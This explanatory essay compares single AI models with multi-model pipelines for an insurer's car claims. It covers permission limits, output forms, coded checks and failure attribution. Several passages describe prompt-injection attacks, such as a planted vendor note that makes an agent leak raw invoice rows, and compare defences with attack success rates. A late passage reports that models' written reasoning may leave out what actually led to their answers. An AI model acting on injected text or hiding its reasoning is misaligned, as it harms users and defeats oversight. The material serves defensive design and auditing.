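L_final is the error in the end result, and each further L is the error in one readable output, such as the list of damaged parts. Each λ sets how much that output matters. Higher values of λ keep the readable outputs accurate but may make the end result less accurate.

Wu and colleagues list reasons why joint training is often impractical. A cloud company may own one of the models, the models may run on incompatible software, or one may need retraining every few hours and another only rarely. A model with hundreds of users also cannot adapt to all of them at once. The insurer buys in its models, so it would face at least the ownership problem. Companies that build self-driving cars control most of their own components, so they can choose more freely, and three of them have come to different conclusions.

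Tesla's system is closest to a single model. In 2024 the company replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network trained to turn camera images into steering and braking. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued in 2025 that no engineer can define a good interface between perception and planning. For instance, it is hard to express whether an animal at the roadside means to cross in a list of objects and positions. Tesla's network can also produce readable outputs, such as a map of occupied space, but the driving decision does not have to depend on them.

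Waymo described a middle position in December 2025. It trains its large driving model end to end, and the model's parts exchange learned numerical representations. The model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which engineers can use for checking and simulation, and a separate layer in the car validates the planned path. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, favours a more divided design. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argues for combining several specialised components, with separate perception systems that back each other up and explicit rules for safe distances. As with checks, the reasoning is that two systems rarely fail together if their errors are independent, though sun glare or heavy rain may affect both.

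Comparing crash rates for Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye systems cannot isolate the effect of handoffs between models, because the systems differ in many other ways. Waymo uses laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and its cars carry passengers without a driver in areas it has mapped in detail. Tesla relies on cameras, and most of its recorded distance comes from customers who supervise the car on roads they choose. Many of Mobileye's systems only assist a human driver, who prevents some crashes and may cause others. Each company also changes its software continually, so one safety record can cover several designs. A fair test would use the same sensors, training data and roads, and change only the interfaces between the models. None of the three companies has published such a test on public roads.

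## What a pipeline lets its operator control

An interface between two models can lose information, but it also gives the operator a place to intervene. Ordinary software at each handoff can limit what a component receives, which tools it may use and what happens to its result.

### Limiting data and tools

The harness can limit what each component can misuse by giving it only the permissions it needs and refusing any other call. Security engineers call this least privilege. In the insurer's pipeline, the vision model needs only the photographs, and the coding model can run its program on a machine with no internet connection. Only the payment program has the bank credentials, so if the language model drafts a letter awarding the driver another €500, it has no tool for sending the money.

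The drawback is that someone has to know in advance what each component will need. Some needs, such as which garage to pay, become known only when the documents arrive. *Trident* (2026), which describes a security design for agents, handles this with templates. An administrator writes a rule in advance, such as allowing one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from the company's own vendor records. Software fills in the account after looking up the vendor. The garage's invoice can then influence which registered garage receives the money, but it can't supply a new account number.

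### Fixing the form of the output

The insurer can require the damage list to contain only certain fields, such as a part chosen from a list of 60, a position and a severity from 1 to 5. Code can reject anything else, so later components never receive a paragraph in place of a number.

A valid form can still contain wrong values, so an insurer can't take validity as evidence that a form is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on filling in forms from articles, transcribed pages and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced a valid form 99.3% of the time, but it got 79.8% of the individual values right and only 46.9% of the forms entirely right. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and most models ran with their reasoning switched off. An insurer would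 probably see fewer serious errors than these figures suggest.

Requiring a fixed format can also make a model's answers worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free answers with formatted ones on mathematics, science and logic questions. All six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost accuracy on average. Qwen3-32B scored 67.1% when it answered freely. Its score was 5.8 points lower when the prompt specified a format, and 8.0 points lower when software also enforced it. Three recent closed models lost no accuracy on average from the prompt instruction alone. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call recovered most of the loss.

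Researchers disagree about where the loss comes from. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the request made little difference, while enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3 on the same task with the same form. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that enforcement improves results when the prompt and the expected output already match the enforced format, so mismatched prompts may explain part of the disagreement. An operator has to measure the effect on its own model, and should keep forms short. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the enforced-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on company filings, using a 369-field form, and got no valid outputs.

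### Keeping private data on a local model

A car claim may include a police report or a doctor's note. The insurer can run a small document reader on its own computers and send only the extracted fields to a model hosted by a supplier. The supplier then never holds the documents, which matters because suppliers set their own rules for keeping data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customer data from Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model, for 30 days to investigate misuse.

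This protection fails if private details end up in the fields the insurer sends out. A fixed form without free-text fields reduces that risk. The letter needs the driver's name, but the hosted model can write a placeholder, which local code can replace with the name.

The main drawback of local models is that they are usually weaker. Gravara and colleagues ran a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the rest required models that cost up to a hundred times as much per question. Larger open models can compete with hosted ones on some work. In the *Trident* experiments, the open Gemma 4 31B completed 74.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.2% for GPT-4.1, all with the same defence. The researchers ran Gemma on a cloud service, but a company could run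 a model of that size on its own server. Open models lost the most performance from fixed output forms, so an insurer that runs models locally and also fixes their output forms may lose performance from each.

### Testing, freezing and replacing one part

Because the vision model outputs a list, the insurer can keep 500 old claims with damage lists that its assessors have agreed on, and test any new vision model against them before putting it into service. It can also freeze the component by keeping the exact version it tested, which protects against unplanned changes but means missing any improvements.

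An insurer can freeze a model completely only if it has the model file. Hosted components may change while keeping the same name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety classifier that the company added to Fable 5 in June. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than the old one did, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic notifies users when this happens. An insurer that tested Fable 5 for its payout programs in early June would still have had a slightly different component in July.

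Some suppliers let customers choose a specific version. Sakana AI, for example, lists versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 of its coordinator Fugu Ultra separately. The plain name "fugu-ultra" currently points to 2.0, so a customer who uses it gets each upgrade without testing it first.

Replacing one component still means retesting the whole pipeline, because a better component can make a later one perform worse, as in the experiments on distance estimates for self-driving cars. A replacement may also respond differently to the same output form, with a difference as large as that between 1.2 and 25.3 points. Gravara and colleagues note, however, that safety filters outside the model can stay in place when the model changes, and that an operator can audit and update them separately.

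### A coded check before the action

Just before the payment, a short program can check that the payee is the policyholder or a registered garage, that the sum matches a fresh calculation and that it is below a limit. This check works the same way whether the model made a mistake or followed a fraudster's instruction. It will also stop some legitimate claims, which a person then has to handle.

The check has to keep a record of earlier calls. With a limit of €2,000 per payment, a program that looks at one payment at a time would allow four payments of €1,250 for the same claim. *Trident* writes its policies as finite automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. One payment moves the claim into a state where no rule allows another payment. The automaton can also save a value, such as the sender of an email, and compare later calls with it.

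Other violations depend on where the data came from. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use email and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a check on that step alone does not detect the violation.

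Their monitor catches such cases by recording, for every file, the origins of everything the agent read to make it, so it can connect the attachment with the raw rows. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of runs with a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, while performance on harmless tasks dropped slightly. It also blocked actions whose history was incomplete.

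Asking a person to approve each action is a much weaker safeguard. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when an ordinary prompt described only the next step. They approved 24.2% when the prompt gave the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a short summary of the combined effect, but they also took 33 seconds instead of 16 and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. With a plain log of the same facts, they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the study was too small to establish that the summary was better than the log.

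As in the auditor example, components that each pass their own checks can still form an unsafe whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone, if the outcome requires abilities from both. Suppose one of the insurer's components can open medical notes but can't send anything, while another can email garages but can't open the notes. Neither can send a medical note to a garage alone, but together they can if the first passes text to the second. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar proof for agents that ask for programs to be run.

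These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and argues that claims about a component's safety mean little without its context of use, including the people and organisation around it. The insurer therefore has to list the outcomes it wants to rule out, such as a medical note leaving the company, and test the assembled pipeline for each one.

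### Keeping outsiders' text away from the component that acts

Much of the text an insurer's models read comes from outside the company. A line in a garage's invoice might give new bank details, and a model that reads the invoice and can also make payments may act on it. Engineers call this prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

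"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six designs. In the simplest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Two others fix the plan before the model reads any outside text, one as a list of steps and the other as a program. Another gives each document to an isolated model that may return only something harmless, such as yes or no. The dual-model design has a reader without tools and a planner with tools, and the planner handles the reader's results through placeholders without seeing their contents. The last removes the user's prompt from the model's context once it is no longer needed.

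The insurer's fixed pipeline already follows the plan-first design, because every claim goes through the same steps and an invoice can't add one. An invoice can still corrupt the data passing through those steps, such as the repair price. The design is harder to apply to model-directed pipelines, because their plan is supposed to depend on what the documents contain.

*Trident* compares several defences on two sets of tasks. In AgentDojo, an established test, most plans don't depend on outside text. In ReplanInject, written for the study, nearly all do. The results below are for GPT-4.1.

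| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Cost per AgentDojo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | $0.012 |
| CaMeL (program written before reading) | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | $0.034 |
| FIDES (trust labels on data) | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | $0.025 |
| FIDES, user may approve exceptions | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | $0.026 |
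| Progent (model-written permissions) | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% | $0.028 |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | $0.119 |

The attack figures are based on the assumption that the user approves every request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and uses code to enforce rules about where it may go. Like CaMeL, FIDES stops nearly every attack but fails to complete about half or more of the ordinary tasks. Progent completes more because it updates its permissions after reading documents, but this also lets an injection widen them.

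Trident separates a planner that never reads raw outside text, a reader that has no tools and a third model that writes the task's rules. The third model sees only trusted inputs: the user's request, the administrator's standing rules and the tool descriptions. The planner may learn from a document only through answers with a finite set of values, and software counts the information in bits. For example, telling the planner which of eight registered garages sent an invoice uses three bits. With n bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ⁿ different courses of action. This limit is loose in practice, because the median run on ReplanInject used at least 19 bits for answers alone, enough to allow over half a million courses of action. The bit limits never took effect in the main experiments, so the protection came from the coded rules, the user's approval and keeping raw text from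 the planner.

No attack on ReplanInject succeeded when the simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Hossain and colleagues' results with volunteers suggest that real users would approve some of these requests.

Trident's own developers made the comparison. They chose older models because newer ones resist many known injections without a defence. On AgentDojo, undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood every attack and completed 86.6% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 79.4% under Trident, so the defence reduced task completion there without improving security. On ReplanInject, however, 12.9% of attacks on undefended Sonnet succeeded. With Sonnet, FIDES with approvals also completed more tasks under attack than Trident did, 75.2% against 64.4%.

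Other studies also find that strict separation reduces task completion when a task depends on outside text. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents that tracks where data comes from, completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Task completion falls less with looser designs. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that two rigid designs, including CaMeL, more than halved ordinary task completion with GPT-4o-mini, while its own layered design slightly raised it. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent reads the outside material and sends short hints to another that acts. This design kept much of the original success rate, but it has no formal guarantee, so a cleverer attack might get through.

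### Several models, or software around one

The same model filled all three roles in every Trident experiment. Software separated the roles by giving each call its own text, tools and permissions. The same test applies to each of the other controls.

| Control | With one general-purpose model | What different models add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data and tools | Works if each call has its own permissions | A narrow model may be unable to misuse a tool at all |
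| Fixed output forms | Works | Little, since a second call can do the formatting |
| Private data kept local | Works only if that model runs locally | A hosted model can do the less private work |
| Testing one part | Works for any step with a recorded result | Little |
| Freezing or replacing one part | A new model changes every step at once | Each part can change separately |
| Coded check before an action | Works | Nothing, since the check is ordinary code |
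| Separating outsiders' text | Works if separate calls read and act | Possibly less chance that one text misleads both |

Most of the control therefore comes from dividing the job into separate calls with code between them, and little comes from the number of models. The insurer could use one general-purpose model for all four steps of the claim and keep nearly everything in the middle column. It would lose most of that if it gave the whole claim to a single run with access to every document and tool. The divided version loses information between calls even if the same model handles them all, so the operator gains control but loses some of the accuracy that a single run might have had.

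Using different models is most useful for running some work locally and some on hosted services, and for changing one part at a time. A less obvious benefit is that a segmentation model that can only mark pixels will never act on an instruction written on a car door, whatever the permissions around it.

### The case for expert orchestration

Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose "expert orchestration" in *Beyond Monoliths*. Most of them work at Martian, a company that develops model routers. In their proposal, independent judge models score thousands of available models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias, and a router uses the scores and the user's preferences to choose a model for each request. A user with a legal question could prioritise legal soundness and see that the request went to a specialised legal model. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that this gives users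 more transparency and control than any single general model can, but it reports no experiment that tests the claim.

Quirke and colleagues use "transparency" in two senses when they argue for it. The first is knowing how well a model has done on a kind of question. Judges would show this, which helps anyone choosing between models. The second is seeing a model's "thinking", which they claim judging also makes more transparent. Yet they describe their framework as concerned with what models do well, not with how models work internally. A legal model with a high score can still give a wrong answer for reasons that nobody can see.

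The judges would also have to be independent of one another. Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one, provided each is right more often than not. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right verdict by majority vote in

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Judges built on similar models probably fall somewhere in between, as the speech systems that shared a language model, and nearly all of its errors, suggest.

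Their claim that an operator can improve one specialist without disturbing other fields holds when a router sends each whole question to one model. It often fails in a pipeline like the insurer's, where one model reads another's output. Their claim about performance is less well supported, since several of the routers tested in 2026 did not beat the best single model. They are more convincing when they say that dividing a request creates natural points for monitoring and narrows what any one model controls. But that advantage comes from dividing the request, so an operator could also get it by calling one model several times.

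They also discuss objections, including that a few companies might come to dominate orchestration itself. Another objection is that general models with tools are good enough, and they reply that only orchestration offers transparent governance and robust oversight. Trident is a counterexample to the claim about oversight, since it puts coded checks and user approval around a single model.

### Coordinators that hide their choices

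Orchestration can also reduce transparency. Fugu's customers can't find out which models handled a request. Sakana AI calls its selection and coordination methods proprietary and says that the routing information is "not exposed by design". Fugu Ultra's usage report gives the number of tokens used for coordination but doesn't name the models.

Only the basic version of Fugu lets customers exclude models themselves. Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max have fixed pools of models, although business customers can ask Sakana about other arrangements. An insurer whose contracts forbid sending customer data to a certain company would have to use the basic version or negotiate with Sakana. In mid-2026, Sakana did not yet offer Fugu in the EU, while it worked on compliance with data-protection law.

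No technical constraint requires a coordinator's choices to be hidden. A fixed table of models, or the visible router that Quirke and colleagues have in mind, would show the insurer where each request went. But when an operator buys coordination as a finished product, the supplier decides how much of it the operator can see.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned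 on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked in the same period to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

In this case, Opus 4.8, from the same supplier, was an adequate substitute for Fable 5. An insurer that used Fable 5 only to compute payouts could have switched that step to Opus 4.8 without changing the rest of its pipeline, while one that used it to process whole claims could also have switched but would have had to retest everything the model did.

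Sakana launched Fugu later that month as protection against such events, saying that if one provider restricts access, Fugu routes around it. This is plausible when one model disappears. However, the three leading models named in Fugu's launch pool all came from American companies, so a wider US order could have removed them together. Customers also become dependent on Sakana.

Using several suppliers can even make a pipeline less dependable. If the claim needs models from three suppliers, and each is available 99.5% of the time independently of the others, all three are available

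0.995³ ≈ 98.5%

of the time. Two interchangeable models for the same step fail together only 0.005² of the time, or 0.0025%. The protection comes from having a substitute for each step, and spreading the steps among suppliers without substitutes adds points of failure. An open model on the insurer's own server is the safest substitute, because no supplier can switch it off remotely. It still needs regular trials on real claims, or the insurer may discover on the day of an outage that its substitute can't fill in the damage form.

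## What the records of a pipeline show, and what they miss

Suppose the insurer's pipeline pays the driver €1,600 instead of €1,250, and an auditor finds the mistake three months later. A good run record shows the auditor almost everything that happened. It is less help than one might expect in finding which component caused the overpayment, and it contains very little evidence of why that component did what it did.

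### The record of one claim

In this example, the vision model labelled the rust on the sill as a scrape, which the policy covers. The run record would look roughly like this.

| Component | Stored input | Stored output |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model | Five photographs, instructions, model version | Four lines of damage, including "sill, scrape, severity 2" |
| Embedding model and search | Damage list, policy version | Clause on collision damage, with its similarity score |
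| Coding model | Damage list, clause, repair prices | A program that adds €350 for the sill, and the sum of €1,600 |
| Language model | Damage list, clause, sum | The letter |
| Controller | Result of every step | Order and time of the steps, checks passed, payment made |

The auditor can establish what happened by following the extra €350 from the damage list to the payment and running the stored program again to get the same sum. To find the component at fault, the auditor also has to look at the photographs and recognise rust. If the damage form offered only "dent", "scrape" and "crack", the vision model had no way to report rust, and the form is at fault rather than the model.

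The record contains only the photograph and the word "scrape", so it doesn't show why the vision model chose that word. An expert system such as MYCIN could list the rules it had applied, but a neural network computes its answer from parameters that don't correspond to stated reasons.

### How often models find the faulty step

Researchers call the second question failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it an exact form. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run with one step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The step is a decisive error if

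Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. In the claim, changing "scrape" to "rust" would bring the payout back to €1,250, so the vision model's step is the decisive error.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. One system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents. An algorithm assembled each of the others for a particular question. Three experts spent 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step at fault, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels.

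Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. Reading everything at once was best at identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct on average, but it found the exact step only 8.7% of the time, less often than random guessing. Reading step by step was best at finding the exact step, at 14.2%, but identified the right agent in only 32% of cases. On the longest records, all three methods almost never found the exact step. Across all the Magentic-One failures, however, the agent each method blamed most often was also the one the experts blamed most often. An insurer could therefore use many unreliable diagnoses to learn which component to improve first.

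Methods for finding the step that caused a failure improved considerably in 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has a model trace the wrong result backwards, choose at most four suspect steps and judge which repair would have made the run succeed. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses ordinary code to select the steps connected with the final result before a model reads them. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the internal numbers a language model computes while reading the record.

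| Method on Who&When | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: exact step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole record at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.5% | 32.8% | 71.4% | 52.4% |
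| Jin and colleagues, trained network | not given | 33.3% | not given | 45.4% |

Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, as the 2025 study did, so their gain came from the method rather than a stronger model. Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each task, which an auditor may not have. Even the best methods miss the exact step in about half of the generated teams' failures and two thirds of Magentic-One's.

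Results on other tests vary much more widely. Luo and colleagues' best exact-step score on LongRCA, whose 1,140 records average 156 steps, was 23.6%. Jin and colleagues' network reached 84.1% and 91.4% on two benchmarks, but it had trained on other records from the same benchmark each time. *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% for the exact step on its main test, whereas Jin and colleagues measured 26.3% and 21.8% for its method on the two parts of Who&When.

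A company that runs the same pipeline thousands of times might reach the higher figures by training on its own failures, but it would need many labelled examples. Jin and colleagues trained on a set with 1,496 failed runs. Labelling that many would take nearly 700 hours at the pace of the Who&When experts. The insurer's fixed pipeline is also an easier case than these benchmarks, because it has four steps with known jobs and its engineers can test each one separately.

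*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that failures are easier to locate when several agents divide the work. Its benchmark has 220 failures, 44 of them from SWE-Agent, a single agent whose planning, editing and tool use the paper labels as separate components. The same method found the right component in 64% of SWE-Agent's failures and the exact step in 30%, compared with 67% and 31% for two multi-agent systems. The systems did different kinds of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

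### Failures without a faulty step

Some failures have no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed the agents' actions to find the first one that made the right result impossible. Of 596 failures, 66 (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up and passed the customer to a human when it could still have finished the job. The insurer's pipeline would fail in a similar way if it closed a claim without asking for a missing photograph.

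By convention, the label for such a failure goes on the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last one. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67 to 96% of the time in their tests. Its accuracy fell to near chance on the failures where replay had confirmed a decisive step. A high attribution score may mean only that the method has learned where labels are usually placed, so an operator should first compare it with this rule's score.

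An auditor also has to notice that a run failed, and the text of the record may not show it. When Naagarajan and Streif asked an open model with 24 billion parameters whether each run had succeeded, it called 99% of the runs failures. They did better by measuring how far the agent's internal numbers lay from those of successful runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.79, while comparing the texts scored 0.55. On failures that produced no tool error, the internal measure dropped to 0.62. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer has only for models it runs itself.

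### Inputs, outputs and pictures

Many systems log what each component produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues found that a model given full records, including the exact text each component received, its settings and its tool results, identified the component responsible in 66% of failures and the exact step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Without the inputs, the auditor can't tell whether the coding model failed to apply the clause on rust or never received it. The same team judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably from the outputs the benchmark provides.

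The insurer's inputs include photographs. In *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 145 of 270 failed runs could not be diagnosed without visual evidence. One agent, filling in a reimbursement form, misread grade B on a worksheet as grade A at step 26, applied a 100% allowance instead of 80% at step 75, and entered an inflated amount at step 83. A text-only log would record the grade as A, without the image needed to spot the mistake.

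Zhao and colleagues scored five models on how well they explained such failures. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of tools, got 75.7 out of 100 for citing relevant evidence but only 39.3 for locating the original error and 35.6 for classifying it. Its accounts of how the error spread were mostly consistent with the record, but they matched few of the events that human annotators had identified. An auditor could easily trust a fluent, well-referenced diagnosis too much.

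Keeping full records can undo some of the privacy the insurer gained by processing documents with a local model, because the insurer has to store photographs, police reports and complete prompts. It can reduce this risk by storing the sensitive inputs locally and putting only references to them in the main log.

### Rerunning the claim with one thing changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a record, however complete, can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. If overpaid claims often contain dark photographs, the darkness may have misled the vision model. Or serious accidents may be photographed at night more often, and serious claims may go wrong for other reasons. The paper proposes testing a suspected cause by restoring the system to a saved point, changing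 only that cause and letting the system continue.

A pipeline makes it fairly easy to test whether a recorded mistake caused a wrong payout. The auditor can replace "scrape" with "rust" in the stored damage list and rerun the search, the calculation and the letter. If the payout becomes €1,250, the "scrape" entry caused the error. With a single model, the auditor can edit the saved transcript in the same way, but only if the model wrote down its judgement of the sill. To investigate why the vision model mistook rust for a scrape, the auditor could brighten the photograph and run that model again. Such trials can show which features of the input matter, but not how the model processes them.

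The restored state has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether it did for 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. The final result was the same in all cases, so an auditor who compared only results would have missed the problem.

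Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, which can give different answers to the same input. The auditor then has to run the original and the changed version many times and compare how often each goes wrong. If the supplier has changed or withdrawn the model since the claim, these runs test a different component from the one that made the mistake.

### Following work from planner to worker to checker

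Luo and colleagues' software uses the record of handoffs to trace a failure to the step that caused it. It works backwards from the final answer, following assignments from one agent to another and distinctive numbers, names and quotations that recur in different steps. In the claim, the figure of €350 would connect the payout with the calculation for the sill. A model then reads the selected steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. On LongRCA with GLM-5.3-Flash, this method found the exact step in 23.6% of failures. The same model found it in 19.3% when it read the full record, which took 2.3 times as many tokens. The links show where information went, but the model still has to judge whether the information was right.

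A planner's mistakes are particularly hard to trace, because a bad plan can look reasonable until an agent fails to carry it out. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to agents that browse the web or read files. Chen and colleagues found that the system's decisive errors cluster early in the run, when the planning happens. Their method located 8% of the errors made in the first third of a run and 52% of those made in the last third.

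Adding a checker can change which component is blamed for a failure. Suppose the insurer also had a model that compared damage lists with photographs, and it missed the vision model's error. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the vision model would still be responsible for the overpayment, because it made the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker if its job was to catch that error, because the run could still have recovered until then. An operator has to decide in advance what each component is responsible for, since this can't be determined from a log afterwards.

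A handoff can also include the evidence behind it. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes Beaver, a system that fills in tables about clinical trials from published papers. Beaver works in stages and links the values it extracts to the text, table or figure that supports them. During development, it used its saved files to find the weakest stage, tried a change there and kept the change only if the results improved. Beaver scored 81.0 out of 100 for agreement with expert records, while two leading coding agents scored 58.6 and 58.5. Eight of the 23 test papers were also used during development, which probably raised Beaver's score.

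The 81.0 measures only whether the values are right, because the benchmark does not check whether each link leads to the evidence for its value. The insurer could adopt the idea by attaching a photograph, with the relevant area marked, to every line of the damage list. It would then have to check a sample of the photographs, since a model can get the photograph wrong as easily as the wording.

### Did anyone measure whether the divided system is easier to audit?

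*Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) compares two ways of grading school essays with GPT-5.1. In one, a single call gave each essay a score from 1 to 6 and a reason. In the other, three calls graded content, structure and language separately, and a fourth, the "Chairman", combined their reports. The study's summary table describes the single call's decisions as "black-box" and the divided system, which uses four times as many calls, as "more auditable".

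With twelve graded examples in the prompts, the divided system matched the human score on 57.1% of 450 essays, compared with 54.0% for the single call, a difference of 14 essays. It did slightly worse on middling essays but much better on the weakest ones, where it matched 22 of 30 scores and the single call matched 14. The examples improved agreement with human graders more than dividing the work did. They raised the single call's agreement from 0.57 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and dividing the work added another 0.03.

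These results concern accuracy. Idowu and Almasoud acknowledge that they did not evaluate the quality or usefulness of the explanations, so they did not measure their claim that the divided system is more auditable. The claim has some basis, because a teacher learns more from separate scores for content, structure and language than from one number. But a single call could also produce three scores if prompted for them. No one tested whether the content grader ignored grammar, as its prompt required.

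The rules for combining scores have a similar weakness. In this system, the final score must be 1 if any specialist gives a 1, but a prompted model applies that rule and could get it wrong. A line of ordinary code would apply it every time. To measure auditability, researchers could plant known errors in the pipeline and the single-model system, give auditors the records from each, and compare how many errors they find and how long they take.

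### The written reasoning of a single model

If a single model handles the whole claim, its harness can also log every photograph the model opens, every clause it looks up and the program it runs to compute the payout. Ordinary software writes this log, so it is as trustworthy as the equivalent part of a pipeline's record. The log may not include a judgement the model makes between two tool calls, such as deciding that the mark on the sill is a scrape.

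That judgement may appear in the model's written reasoning, but the model writes this text itself and may leave out what led to the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how frontier models solve problems. Pipelines that use reasoning models are also affected, because a vision or coding model can leave out what led to its output in the same way.

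The pipeline still has the advantage that its coding model never sees the photographs, so anything it uses to compute the payout must be in the damage list. A single model might write a similar list for the auditor but base the payout on something else in the photographs. Separate calls to one general-purpose model give the same assurance, but only if the call that computes the payout receives the list without the photographs.

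### What regulators require

The EU AI Act requires record-keeping for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Car claims are not on the list, so the requirement would probably not cover the insurer's pipeline, though it would cover a similar one for pricing life insurance.

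Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Its provider and the companies that use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years, which must explain how the software components feed into one another. People seriously affected by certain decisions can request an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

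These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The Act's duties apply to the system as a whole, so it doesn't favour a divided design. A single model can meet the logging requirement if its harness records the relevant events. The Act also requires an explanation of the decision, and a damage list, a clause and a calculation could serve whether one model or four produced them. A divided system has more connections to document, though its engineers will already have defined most of them.

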